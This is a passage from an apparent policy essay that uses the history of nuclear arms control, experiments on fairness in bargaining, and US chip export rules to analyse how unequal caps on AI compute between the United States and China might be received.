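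Nixon could accept this partly because the United States compared worst with the Soviet Union in launchers, and the agreement did not cover its advantages elsewhere. The United States had more than twice as many long-range warheads, about three times as many long-range bombers, and bases in Europe and Asia from which shorter-range aircraft could reach Soviet territory.

The freeze also stopped Soviet programmes but no American ones. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, estimated that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978, however much Congress spent on it.

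Whether the deal looked good depended on the baseline. According to an analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters compared the limits with what each side would have had five years later without an agreement, and not with 1969, when the talks began and the Soviet Union had fewer launchers. A government defending an AI cap to its legislature would face the same choice, and its opponents would probably use the other baseline.

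### The Senate asks for equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the Soviet Union and favoured missile defences, proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement rather than trying to defeat the agreement itself. The amendment urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. It was only a request, but a later treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate's votes.

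Jackson was less clear about what had to be equal. Michael Krepon collected Jackson's speeches in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). On 3 August Jackson asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers with an allowance for throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. On 7 September he added bombers. Counting bombers narrows the American deficit in 1972, while counting throw-weight widens it, because Soviet missiles were larger. Krepon thinks the vagueness served Jackson well, since he could decide later whether a treaty met his standard. Jackson decided that the next treaty, SALT II, did not.

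In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film about the treaties, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recalls that the imbalance worried him deeply, but he supported the agreement because Nixon promised to modernise American forces. A commentary reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) noted with some irony that while the Senate debated equality, the Pentagon let it be known that it would develop new multiple warheads able to destroy missile silos.

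The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union but objected to having fewer launchers. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon and then for President Gerald Ford, gave Brezhnev one reason. A State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that it would make no strategic difference whether the Soviet Union had 200 or 300 heavy missiles with multiple warheads, but that a limit would still have "significant symbolic importance in the United States".

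Jackson's worry about throw-weight also had a practical basis, though. The American lead in warheads depended on a technology that the Soviet Union was bound to master, and the larger Soviet missiles could then carry more warheads than American ones. Having fewer launchers might have been harmless in 1972 but dangerous ten years later. The record doesn't show how many of the 56 senators shared this reasoning and how many simply objected to the unequal totals of 1,054 and 1,618.

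Either motive could cause trouble for an AI treaty that counts chips. Suppose a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an American one. A treaty that gave both countries equal compute would then allow China three times as many chips. A senator could describe that as a three-to-one advantage for China, and would be partly right if Chinese chips were likely to improve. Setting the limit in FLOP per second would avoid the three-to-one figure.

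### From Vladivostok to New START

When the talks resumed, the United States wanted both sides to have equal numbers of delivery vehicles, meaning missile launchers and long-range bombers combined. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that the Soviet Union also wanted to count American aircraft based near its borders. Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles and that the nearby aircraft would not count.

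| Agreement | Delivery vehicles, each side | Warheads, each side |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 | No limit, but only 1,320 missiles could carry several |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Limits on the number per missile |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed | 1,550 deployed |

The equal ceiling was easy to accept partly because it was high. Two weeks after the summit, an *Aviation Week* (1974) editorial complained that the deal let both countries do "pretty much what they already contemplated". Reductions came later. The Senate never voted on SALT II because President Jimmy Carter asked it to stop considering the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both governments largely respected the treaty's limits until 1986.

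Equal limits could require unequal cuts. START I allowed each side 154 heavy missiles. The United States had none and the Soviet Union had 308, so only the Soviet Union had to make cuts, halving its heavy missile force. Negotiators thus reduced the Soviet advantage in throw-weight without writing unequal limits into the treaty.

As inspections improved, nuclear treaties changed what they counted. SALT I relied on satellites, which can detect silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so it limited launchers. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and let inspectors check that none carried more. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The treaty's three central limits, listed in Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), included a total of 800 launchers and bombers, whether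 deployed or not. An AI agreement could also begin with a limit on hardware, in this case chips, and move to training runs or capabilities once each side had accepted closer inspections, though the nuclear powers took nearly forty years to make a similar change.

### What equal ceilings left out

The largest omission was the number of warheads on each missile, which neither SALT I nor the Vladivostok deal limited. In the late 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, attributes this omission to a delay in the talks, which were due to open in the autumn of 1968 but began a year later. In the meantime the United States tested MIRVs successfully, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

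A fixed number of launchers then allowed many more warheads. A side with one warhead on each of 2,400 delivery vehicles could put ten on each of 1,320 of them, leave one on each of the rest, and have 14,280 warheads, almost six times as many, without breaking the ceiling. By the mid-1980s each superpower had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads.

MIRVs also made the balance less stable. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys. A missile with ten warheads can threaten several silos, so whoever fires first gains an advantage. Kissinger said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about this a few years earlier.

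The United States had left MIRVs out because it was ahead, and the exemption stopped being an advantage once the Soviet Union caught up. The same could happen with an exemption for AI methods. Washington may prefer to limit chips and leave methods unrestricted while American labs have better methods. But the American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years, and the best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind the best American ones.

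Limits on quality depended on definitions that the two sides could not always agree on. SALT I prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define a heavy missile. The Americans announced their own definition, anything significantly larger than the biggest light missile in service, but the Soviet Union never accepted it. A few years later the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced, and American critics called this cheating. The treaty's one measurable rule, a limit of 10 to 15 per cent on enlarging silos, had not prevented the deployment.

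Allied forces were a third gap. In 1972 the Soviet delegation declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines, the Soviet Union could add an equal number of its own, a claim the United States rejected. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records Brezhnev recalling at Vladivostok that his side had also raised the question of American forward bases, then agreed to leave it aside. The Soviet Union had to plan for all these forces whether or not a treaty counted them, so its negotiators insisted on adding "equal security" to the principle of equality. The phrase "equality and equal security" appears in the guidelines drafted after Vladivostok, in the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, and in the SALT II text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Washington could read it as meaning equal numbers, while Moscow could read it as meaning compensation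 for everything the numbers omitted.

None of the treaties in the table covered shorter-range weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile in March 2026 at about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were for long-range forces. New START would not have limited the other 2,000 or so, even if it had still been in force.

### A limit by category

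The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, divides states into two groups instead of allowing them equal numbers of weapons. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty sets no limit on their arsenals. These states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants.

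In exchange, they receive a right to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment under Article VI that all members, including the five, will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The preamble of the 1972 Interim Agreement mentions this commitment, so the superpowers could present their own bargain as a step towards keeping it.

India refused to sign. Its government objected that the treaty required most countries to give up nuclear weapons permanently and verifiably, while the five promised only to negotiate, with no deadline. The cut-off date made this worse, because China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, had tested its first bomb in 1964 and so was allowed to keep its weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear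 apartheid".

Most governments did not agree, or did not agree strongly enough to stay out of the treaty. By the usual count, 191 states have joined, more than any other nuclear arms control treaty. France and China joined only in 1992. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. Up to the end of 2025, only North Korea had announced its withdrawal, which it did in January 2003, three years before it tested a nuclear weapon.

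The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best record of any openly unequal limit, but much of that success was easy to achieve. Most members had no plans to build a bomb, and many had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection. They also gained from the same promise by their neighbours. The treaty also succeeded in a few harder cases. South Africa dismantled six weapons before joining in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as non-nuclear states and gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. But the treaty did much less to restrain the countries that most wanted a bomb. Four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today are outside it.

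The five nuclear-weapon states have only partly kept their side of the bargain. The total number of warheads worldwide has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,187. Kristensen and Korda attribute the continuing decline entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads. The number of warheads available for use rose by roughly 130 in 2025.

A treaty that sorts countries into categories suits great powers dealing with everyone else. Ford and Brezhnev argued over their own limits at Vladivostok but agreed at once to press the remaining "laggards" to sign, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to agree on which other countries may train frontier models than on their own compute limits. But the categories would need a cutoff date, and a country that expected to reach the frontier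 a year later would have the same reason to refuse as India did.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, but Trump declined and called for a new treaty.

American officials blamed the treaty's two-party design as well as its terms. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the next day that China had used the time while the United States and Russia held back to expand its arsenal at a historic pace. He expected it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Russia replied that Britain and France should then join the talks too. The British ambassador said the talks should concentrate on the three largest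 arsenals, according to NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'*.

Equal ceilings are harder to arrange among three rivals than between two, as Britain's worry about a combined Japanese and French fleet had shown in 1921. If three states may each have 1,550 warheads, each could face 3,100 held by the other two. If one state insists on matching its two rivals combined, the three cannot have an equal ceiling.

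Kristensen and Korda note that when the treaty's limits ended, so did the official declarations on American and Russian forces, which both governments and outside researchers had relied on. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), by its director, Daryl Kimball, proposes that all five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to the expired treaty. No such negotiations have begun.

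### China's answer

China has refused for years to join three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States were ready to come down to China's level, but added that he knew this would not happen. At the time, China had about 320 warheads and the United States and Russia had at least 5,000 each, according to CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020). The Associated Press (2020) understood Fu to be asking for parity among all three.

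China's arsenal has nearly doubled since then. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. China's argument has stayed the same. In October 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were on an entirely different scale and that asking it to join disarmament talks was neither fair nor reasonable (UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*). On the same day China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions" (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)). He plainly meant the United States, although Russia has more warheads.

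There may have been some movement in November. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on the 19th and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable. But Xi's published statement left out the usual condition that the two larger powers must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, but his account is the only evidence for this offer.

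If he reported it correctly, China was asking for much less than in 2020. The table compares it with other outcomes.

| Outcome | US warheads | Chinese warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, or a freeze at that level | 5,042 | 620 | 8.1:1 |
| Both cut by half | 2,521 | 310 | 8.1:1 |
| US gives up 2,000, China stops building | 3,042 | 620 | 4.9:1 |
| No agreement, China reaches 1,000 | 5,042 | 1,000 | 5:1 |
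| US comes down to China's level | 620 | 620 | 1:1 |

If DiNanno's forecast is right, the reported offer would give China almost the same ratio as its own build-up would, but sooner. The United States might also give up less than it seems, because more than 1,000 of its warheads are already retired and waiting for dismantling. If these counted toward the 2,000, fewer than 1,000 would come from usable forces.

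The ratio depends on what one counts. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Yet it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage and may have deployed no more than 34. Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could have multiplied its deployed force by 45. A ceiling on launchers, like the one in SALT I, would already restrict China.

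China could therefore join an equal ceiling like New START's without giving up any warheads. It presumably objects less to the number than to the declarations and inspections that would come with it, which are riskier for the side with fewer weapons. It may also want to finish building first. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) argues that China is aiming for near-parity with the United States and will accept no real limits until it gets there. It recommends an American build-up to change China's mind, as fear of American shipyards helped persuade Japan and Britain to accept limits in 1921. Fu's condition fits this theory, but it equally fits a government that considers unequal limits unfair. Only a serious offer of deep American cuts, which no American president has made, could show which explanation is right.

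The nuclear gap of about eight to one is close to the estimated gap of nine to one in AI compute, so a freeze or an equal percentage cut in compute would put China in much the same position it has rejected for warheads. The comparison is imperfect because a country needs only enough warheads to retaliate after an attack, whereas more compute is useful at any level. China was content for decades with a few hundred warheads while its rivals had tens of thousands. It still would not sign an agreement confirming that inferiority, even though it had chosen it freely, so it will probably be no more willing to confirm its inferiority in compute, which it is trying to escape.

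## How weaker parties see unequal limits

Governments that reject unequal limits usually call them unfair, but the word can cover three separate complaints:

- **Security:** the limit leaves the state too weak to defend itself against its rival.
- **Growth:** the limit keeps the state poorer or less advanced than it could be.
- **Status:** the limit ranks the state below others.

The security complaint depends on the gap between the state and its rival, while the growth complaint depends on the state's own total. A state could make the status complaint even if the limit never changed what it built.

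Suppose a treaty limits state A to 50 units of compute and state B to 30. The table shows which of B's complaints each of several changes would address.

| Change to the treaty | Security | Growth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits double, to 100 and 60 | No | Yes | No |
| A's limit falls to 40, B's stays at 30 | Yes | No | Partly |
| A gives B cheap access to its models and data centres | No | Yes | No |
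| Both limits become 50, but B can build only 30 | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, an equal ceiling of 50 gives B only formal equality if B can't build more than 30 units while the treaty lasts. If B still insists on that ceiling, it cares about rank or expects to build more later than it admits. The third row shows that addressing one complaint can make another worse, because a state that rents its rival's data centres grows faster but depends on a rival that can cut it off.

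### Status and Japan's withdrawal

In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko use psychological research on groups to explain how states respond to low rank. A state can adopt the habits of the leading powers in the hope of joining their circle. It can compete with them at whatever they value, usually military strength. Or it can seek recognition in a different field. States tend to choose the first course if the circle seems open to newcomers, and to compete if it seems closed and the ranking looks illegitimate or unstable.

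Steven Ward's *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) argues that when a rising state concludes it will never get the status it seeks, its leaders have less reason to respect the international order, and hardliners can accuse moderates of accepting humiliation. Japan is one of his main cases. In 1919 the Paris peace conference rejected Japan's proposal to write racial equality into the League of Nations covenant. In 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants, although an ordinary quota would have admitted only a few hundred a year. Because the material loss was so small, the anger in Japan is good evidence that rank mattered in its own right. In 1933 the League refused to recognise Japan's puppet state in Manchuria, and Japan announced its withdrawal.

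Japan kept to the 60 per cent ratio for more than a decade before leaving the naval treaties. This is a difficulty for explaining its exit by status, since the ratio was as unequal in 1922 as in 1934. Ward's theory can account for the delay because it concerns the belief that advancement is impossible, and this belief grew with each rejection. The ratio also didn't look like a plain insult at first, because it made Japan one of the three leading naval powers, well ahead of France and Italy. How humiliating a state finds its ratio depends on which states it compares itself with. France, for example, resented its parity with Italy more than its inferiority to Britain.

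The form of Japan's demand in 1934 also supports Ward. The navy had long considered 70 per cent of American strength enough for defence, yet it now asked for the same maximum as the United States. Other evidence fits the status explanation less well. The navy had based its earlier target on combat calculations, and in 1930 its staff objected to parity in submarines because they needed more than parity allowed. The navy also hid the battleship *Yamato*, which couldn't raise Japan's rank while it was secret. The navy may even have demanded equality to end the treaty, since it could expect the Americans to refuse. On balance, security explains why the navy wanted more ships, while status helps explain why its demand for formal equality became so popular.

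Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) provides a broader test. It used the network of diplomatic missions to estimate how much recognition each state received, and found that states with less recognition than their power would predict were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. This is a correlation, and starting a war is a much bigger step than leaving a treaty, but the finding shows that the Japanese case isn't a complete exception.

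### What people refuse in experiments

The simplest experiment on unequal terms is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People reject offers below a fifth of the total about half the time, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) described this behaviour with a formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For a player who receives less than the other,

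U = own share − α × (other's share − own share)

where α measures how much the player dislikes being behind. The player refuses if U is negative, which happens when the offer is below

α / (1 + 2α)

Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that about 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent an α of 0.5, 30 per cent an α of 1, and 10 per cent an α of 4. The next table applies their estimates to ratios that negotiators might consider for compute.

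| Ratio | Weaker side's share | People who would refuse this split |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 10% | 70% |
| 5:1 | 17% | 70% |
| 5:2 | 29% | 40% |
| 5:3 | 37.5% | 10% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0% |

These figures suggest that a modest move from 9:1 to 5:1 might not win anyone over. But refusing an AI cap would not leave both sides with nothing. In the earlier cheating example, A is 80 a year ahead of B both under a 9:1 cap and in an open race. If B dislikes only the gap, refusing doesn't help, because B would be just as far behind without a treaty. To refuse a 9:1 cap on grounds of fairness, B must object to agreeing to the inequality, not just to the inequality itself.

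Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) separated these motives in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. Proposers chose between two ways to split 10 points, one of which was always to keep 8 and offer 2. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders refused the 8:2 offer. When both options were 8:2, so the proposer had no real choice, 18 per cent refused. When the alternative was to keep all 10 points, only 9 per cent refused. The 8:2 offer was the same each time, so the differences came from what responders inferred about the proposer.

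An American offer of 9:1 would look worse if Beijing believed Washington could easily have offered 5:3, but it might look better if the Senate had plainly ruled out anything more generous.

Whether the weaker side accepts unequal terms also depends on how the stronger side got its advantage. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues let some players earn the right to propose the split by doing well on a quiz. These players offered less than those chosen at random, and responders still rarely refused. Americans tend to think their companies earned the lead in compute, but Chinese officials attribute much of it to export controls, so they have less reason to accept it as a starting point.

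In *Fair Is Fair*, Joshua Kertzer and Brian Rathbun (2015) used a laboratory bargaining game and diplomatic archives. They first measured whether each player generally cared about other people's results. Players who did were less inclined to exploit a strong bargaining position, and pairs of them reached agreement more easily. But when they faced a consistently selfish partner, they became just as selfish. Kertzer and Rathbun found similar patterns in British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. A stronger party that uses every advantage may therefore turn even negotiators who care about others' results against a deal.

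In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) let political and military leaders on an executive course at Harvard keep putting real money into a losing venture. Those he led to fear a loss of status put in more. Feeling powerful reduced this effect. If governments behave similarly, a weaker state that feels demoted may keep racing longer than its interests justify.

### Public support for sharing a burden

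Even if negotiators agree on what is fair between two parties, they still have to satisfy their publics. The best evidence on this comes from climate agreements, because countries have to divide costs and start from very different levels of emissions. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) surveyed about 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical agreements that varied at random in cost, membership, enforcement and burden-sharing.

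Support was higher for agreements that cost less, included more countries and imposed a small penalty for violations. Respondents also preferred familiar fairness rules, such as payment in proportion to emissions, to a rule under which only rich countries paid. The pattern was much the same in all four countries, but all four are rich, so the survey is better evidence about the stronger side of a bargain than the weaker one.

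In *A Fair Share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked people in the United States and China which rule for limiting emissions they preferred. Americans most liked a rule based on current emissions and least liked one giving every person an equal right to emit. Chinese respondents most liked a rule based on historical emissions and least liked the one based on current emissions. Overall, people favoured the rule that was cheapest for their own country.

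All these rules have counterparts for compute. A percentage cut starts from current holdings, as did the climate rule the Americans preferred. An equal allowance per person would let China hold about four times as much compute as the United States, because its population is about four times as large. Each government could probably find a respectable principle that suits its interests, so calling a ratio fair will do little to resolve disagreements.

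### From volunteers to governments

*The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck et al., 2014) found that 102 American policy and business leaders, who had an average of 21 years' experience, were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. The most experienced leaders made the highest demands.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 experimental effects measured in both elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate the differences. But governments decide in groups, and this may make them more pragmatic. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv (1998) had groups of three play the ultimatum game against each other. Groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less.

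Institutions also determine whose sense of fairness affects a decision. In 1922, for example, Japan's navy minister overruled his officers. The experiments make it plausible that officials would refuse a beneficial deal if its terms were unequal, but they can't predict the ratio at which China's Politburo would do so. Government reactions to real limits are more useful for estimating that ratio.

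### The chip rule that put countries in tiers

American export rules on AI chips are the closest any government has come to national compute caps. The United States imposed them on other countries and, unlike in a treaty, did not have to limit itself. Other states did not have to agree to the rules, so their reactions show what they resented more clearly than what they would have accepted.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries fell into a middle tier, each with a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That was about 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. The quota covered only imports, so chips a country already had did not count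 toward it, and neither did small orders.

The quota was the same for very different countries. India and Portugal had the same quota, although India has more than a hundred times as many people. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States, and approved companies could get much more.

The rule also set proportional caps, which applied to companies rather than countries. An approved American cloud company had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's quota. This would have helped Malaysia's growth but left an American company in control of most of its compute.

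The middle tier included 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the EU commissioners for technology and trade, replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Poland, which spends heavily on defence and hosts American troops, protested at being ranked below Germany and France.

Few middle-tier countries were close to 50,000 chips, so most lost little immediately. India's government, for example, announced a national pool of about 18,700 chips that same month. It was reasonable to worry about future growth, since demand was rising quickly and the quota ran for three years. But the Europeans objected mainly to the lower status of being classed with countries that Washington trusted less.

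Growth mattered more to the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to build some of the world's largest data centres. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary deal with the Trump administration that, according to Reuters, could let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Over three years, that would have been 30 times its original quota.

Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The government, which had inherited this ranking from the previous administration, also wanted to sell more chips.

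The formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), or about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The new rule ranks far fewer countries than the old one, but a Malaysian company still faces tighter limits in Malaysia than an American company does.

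### A ratio cap on one chip

In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. One of the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is that, for each type of chip, a seller may ship to China at most half the computing power it ships to customers in the United States. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers can buy up to 500,000.

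This makes the rule a 2:1 ratio cap, but only on sales of a single product, so it doesn't fix the ratio between the two countries' totals. Suppose American companies buy 500,000 H200s, plus newer chips equivalent to another three million H200s. China can buy 250,000 H200s, so the ratio of new purchases is 14:1. China's allowance also shrinks when an American company chooses a newer chip over an H200, a choice China can't influence.

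The rule also sets conditions unrelated to quantity. Chinese buyers must screen their customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) adds that Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips at the same time. Chips bound for China must enter the United States for testing, so the US government takes a share of their price.

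By May 2026 Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary by Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai. Each buyer could have received more chips than the diffusion rule allowed most countries. Together they could have bought about 750,000, enough to increase China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 by 40 per cent. But Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips.

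China's hesitation to accept Nvidia chips on American conditions is the best available evidence of how it sees a limit that would leave it better off but subordinate. Fudan University gives three reasons for the hesitation. Chips that pass through American laboratories might give American intelligence hidden access. Dependence on Nvidia could hold back China's own chipmakers, which had 41 per cent of the domestic market in 2025. And accepting the conditions could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain.

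The third reason is about status, but it is impossible to tell how much it contributed, because the other two would justify the same decision. All three reasons also suggest which terms would be easier to accept. Testing in a neutral country would reduce the fear of tampering, and China would find it easier to buy under a limit it had helped to write.

### How China has responded to calls for pacing

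Chinese commentators were sceptical of pacing well before Amodei's September essay. Anthropic had called for a conditional global pause on 4 June 2026, three days after it filed confidentially to go public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) connects the two events. The paper questions whether anyone could verify a pause, partly because American AI companies increasingly work on classified military networks. It also notes reports that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations while asking everyone else to slow down. The complaint is about security, because a Chinese government that paused would have to trust that secret American projects had paused too.

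The reaction became much sharper after Amodei set out his plan in September. A Global Times commentary, reposted by Beijing Daily as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), calls the plan a Cold War script. It objects that the United States would first cut off China's chips to widen the gap and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. The commentary still accepts that AI could escape human control and describes this as a problem for all of humanity.

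In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology commentator Xiang Ligang points out the same contradiction, that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation could look like if the United States also restricts China's access to frontier compute. Both object to a baseline that one side can change before the talks begin.

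The official reaction was milder than the press reaction. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called for AI development that is open and benefits everyone, and warned that threat narratives would disrupt global governance. He neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown. The Commerce Ministry's view is less clear. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the ministry calling the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". The Los Angeles Times, however, links the ministry's similar remarks about an American monopoly to a separate dispute over distillation.

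On 1 December the ministry said that the new American rules on remote access were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The Institute for Progress had expected China to get almost a third of its advanced compute through remote access to rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Yet a week after the rule came out, China extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States, so the ministry's angry statement doesn't show that Beijing will walk away from a wider deal that it values.

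Status is most visible in arguments about who writes the rules. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In Larson and Shevchenko's terms, a closed club gives a rising state more reason to compete. Another China Daily essay, reproduced in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), says China is no longer merely catching up and is one of the world's leading AI powers.

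China is also seeking recognition for its open models, an area where the United States is weaker. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a column in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) contrasts China's open models, which African developers widely use, with American restrictions that create an artificial "technology gap". China would therefore lose status as well as customers if a cap also restricted the release of open models.

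The United States might find it easier to offer China recognition than compute. When Bessent announced talks between "the two AI superpowers" in May, he also said that China was substantially behind, but Fudan University took the announcement as the first public American admission that China could stand on an equal footing. A treaty could give both countries equal votes and inspection rights even if their compute limits differed. Equal status would not address security or growth, and it might not reduce resentment for long. Japan was a founding member of the naval treaty system and still came to resent its lower limits.

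A Chinese government willing to accept a lower cap would still need to know what cap would satisfy Washington. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people there how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer, and that the policies they favoured implied a larger lead is always better. Qian considers this anxiety about the lead more psychological than technical. If that is right, Beijing could concede a ratio and still face demands for a wider one, which gives it a practical reason to insist on equal caps whether or not it cares about status.

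## How proposals would divide a limit between the United States and China

The main American proposals for slowing AI don't specify China's share of a limit, and they differ on whether China should stay behind. Anthropic wants the United States to keep or extend its lead. The AI Futures Project would let Chinese companies approach the frontier. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, want the United States to use its ability to hold China back as leverage in negotiations. Each position implies a form of cap, even where the cap isn't stated.

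### Slowing down without giving up the lead

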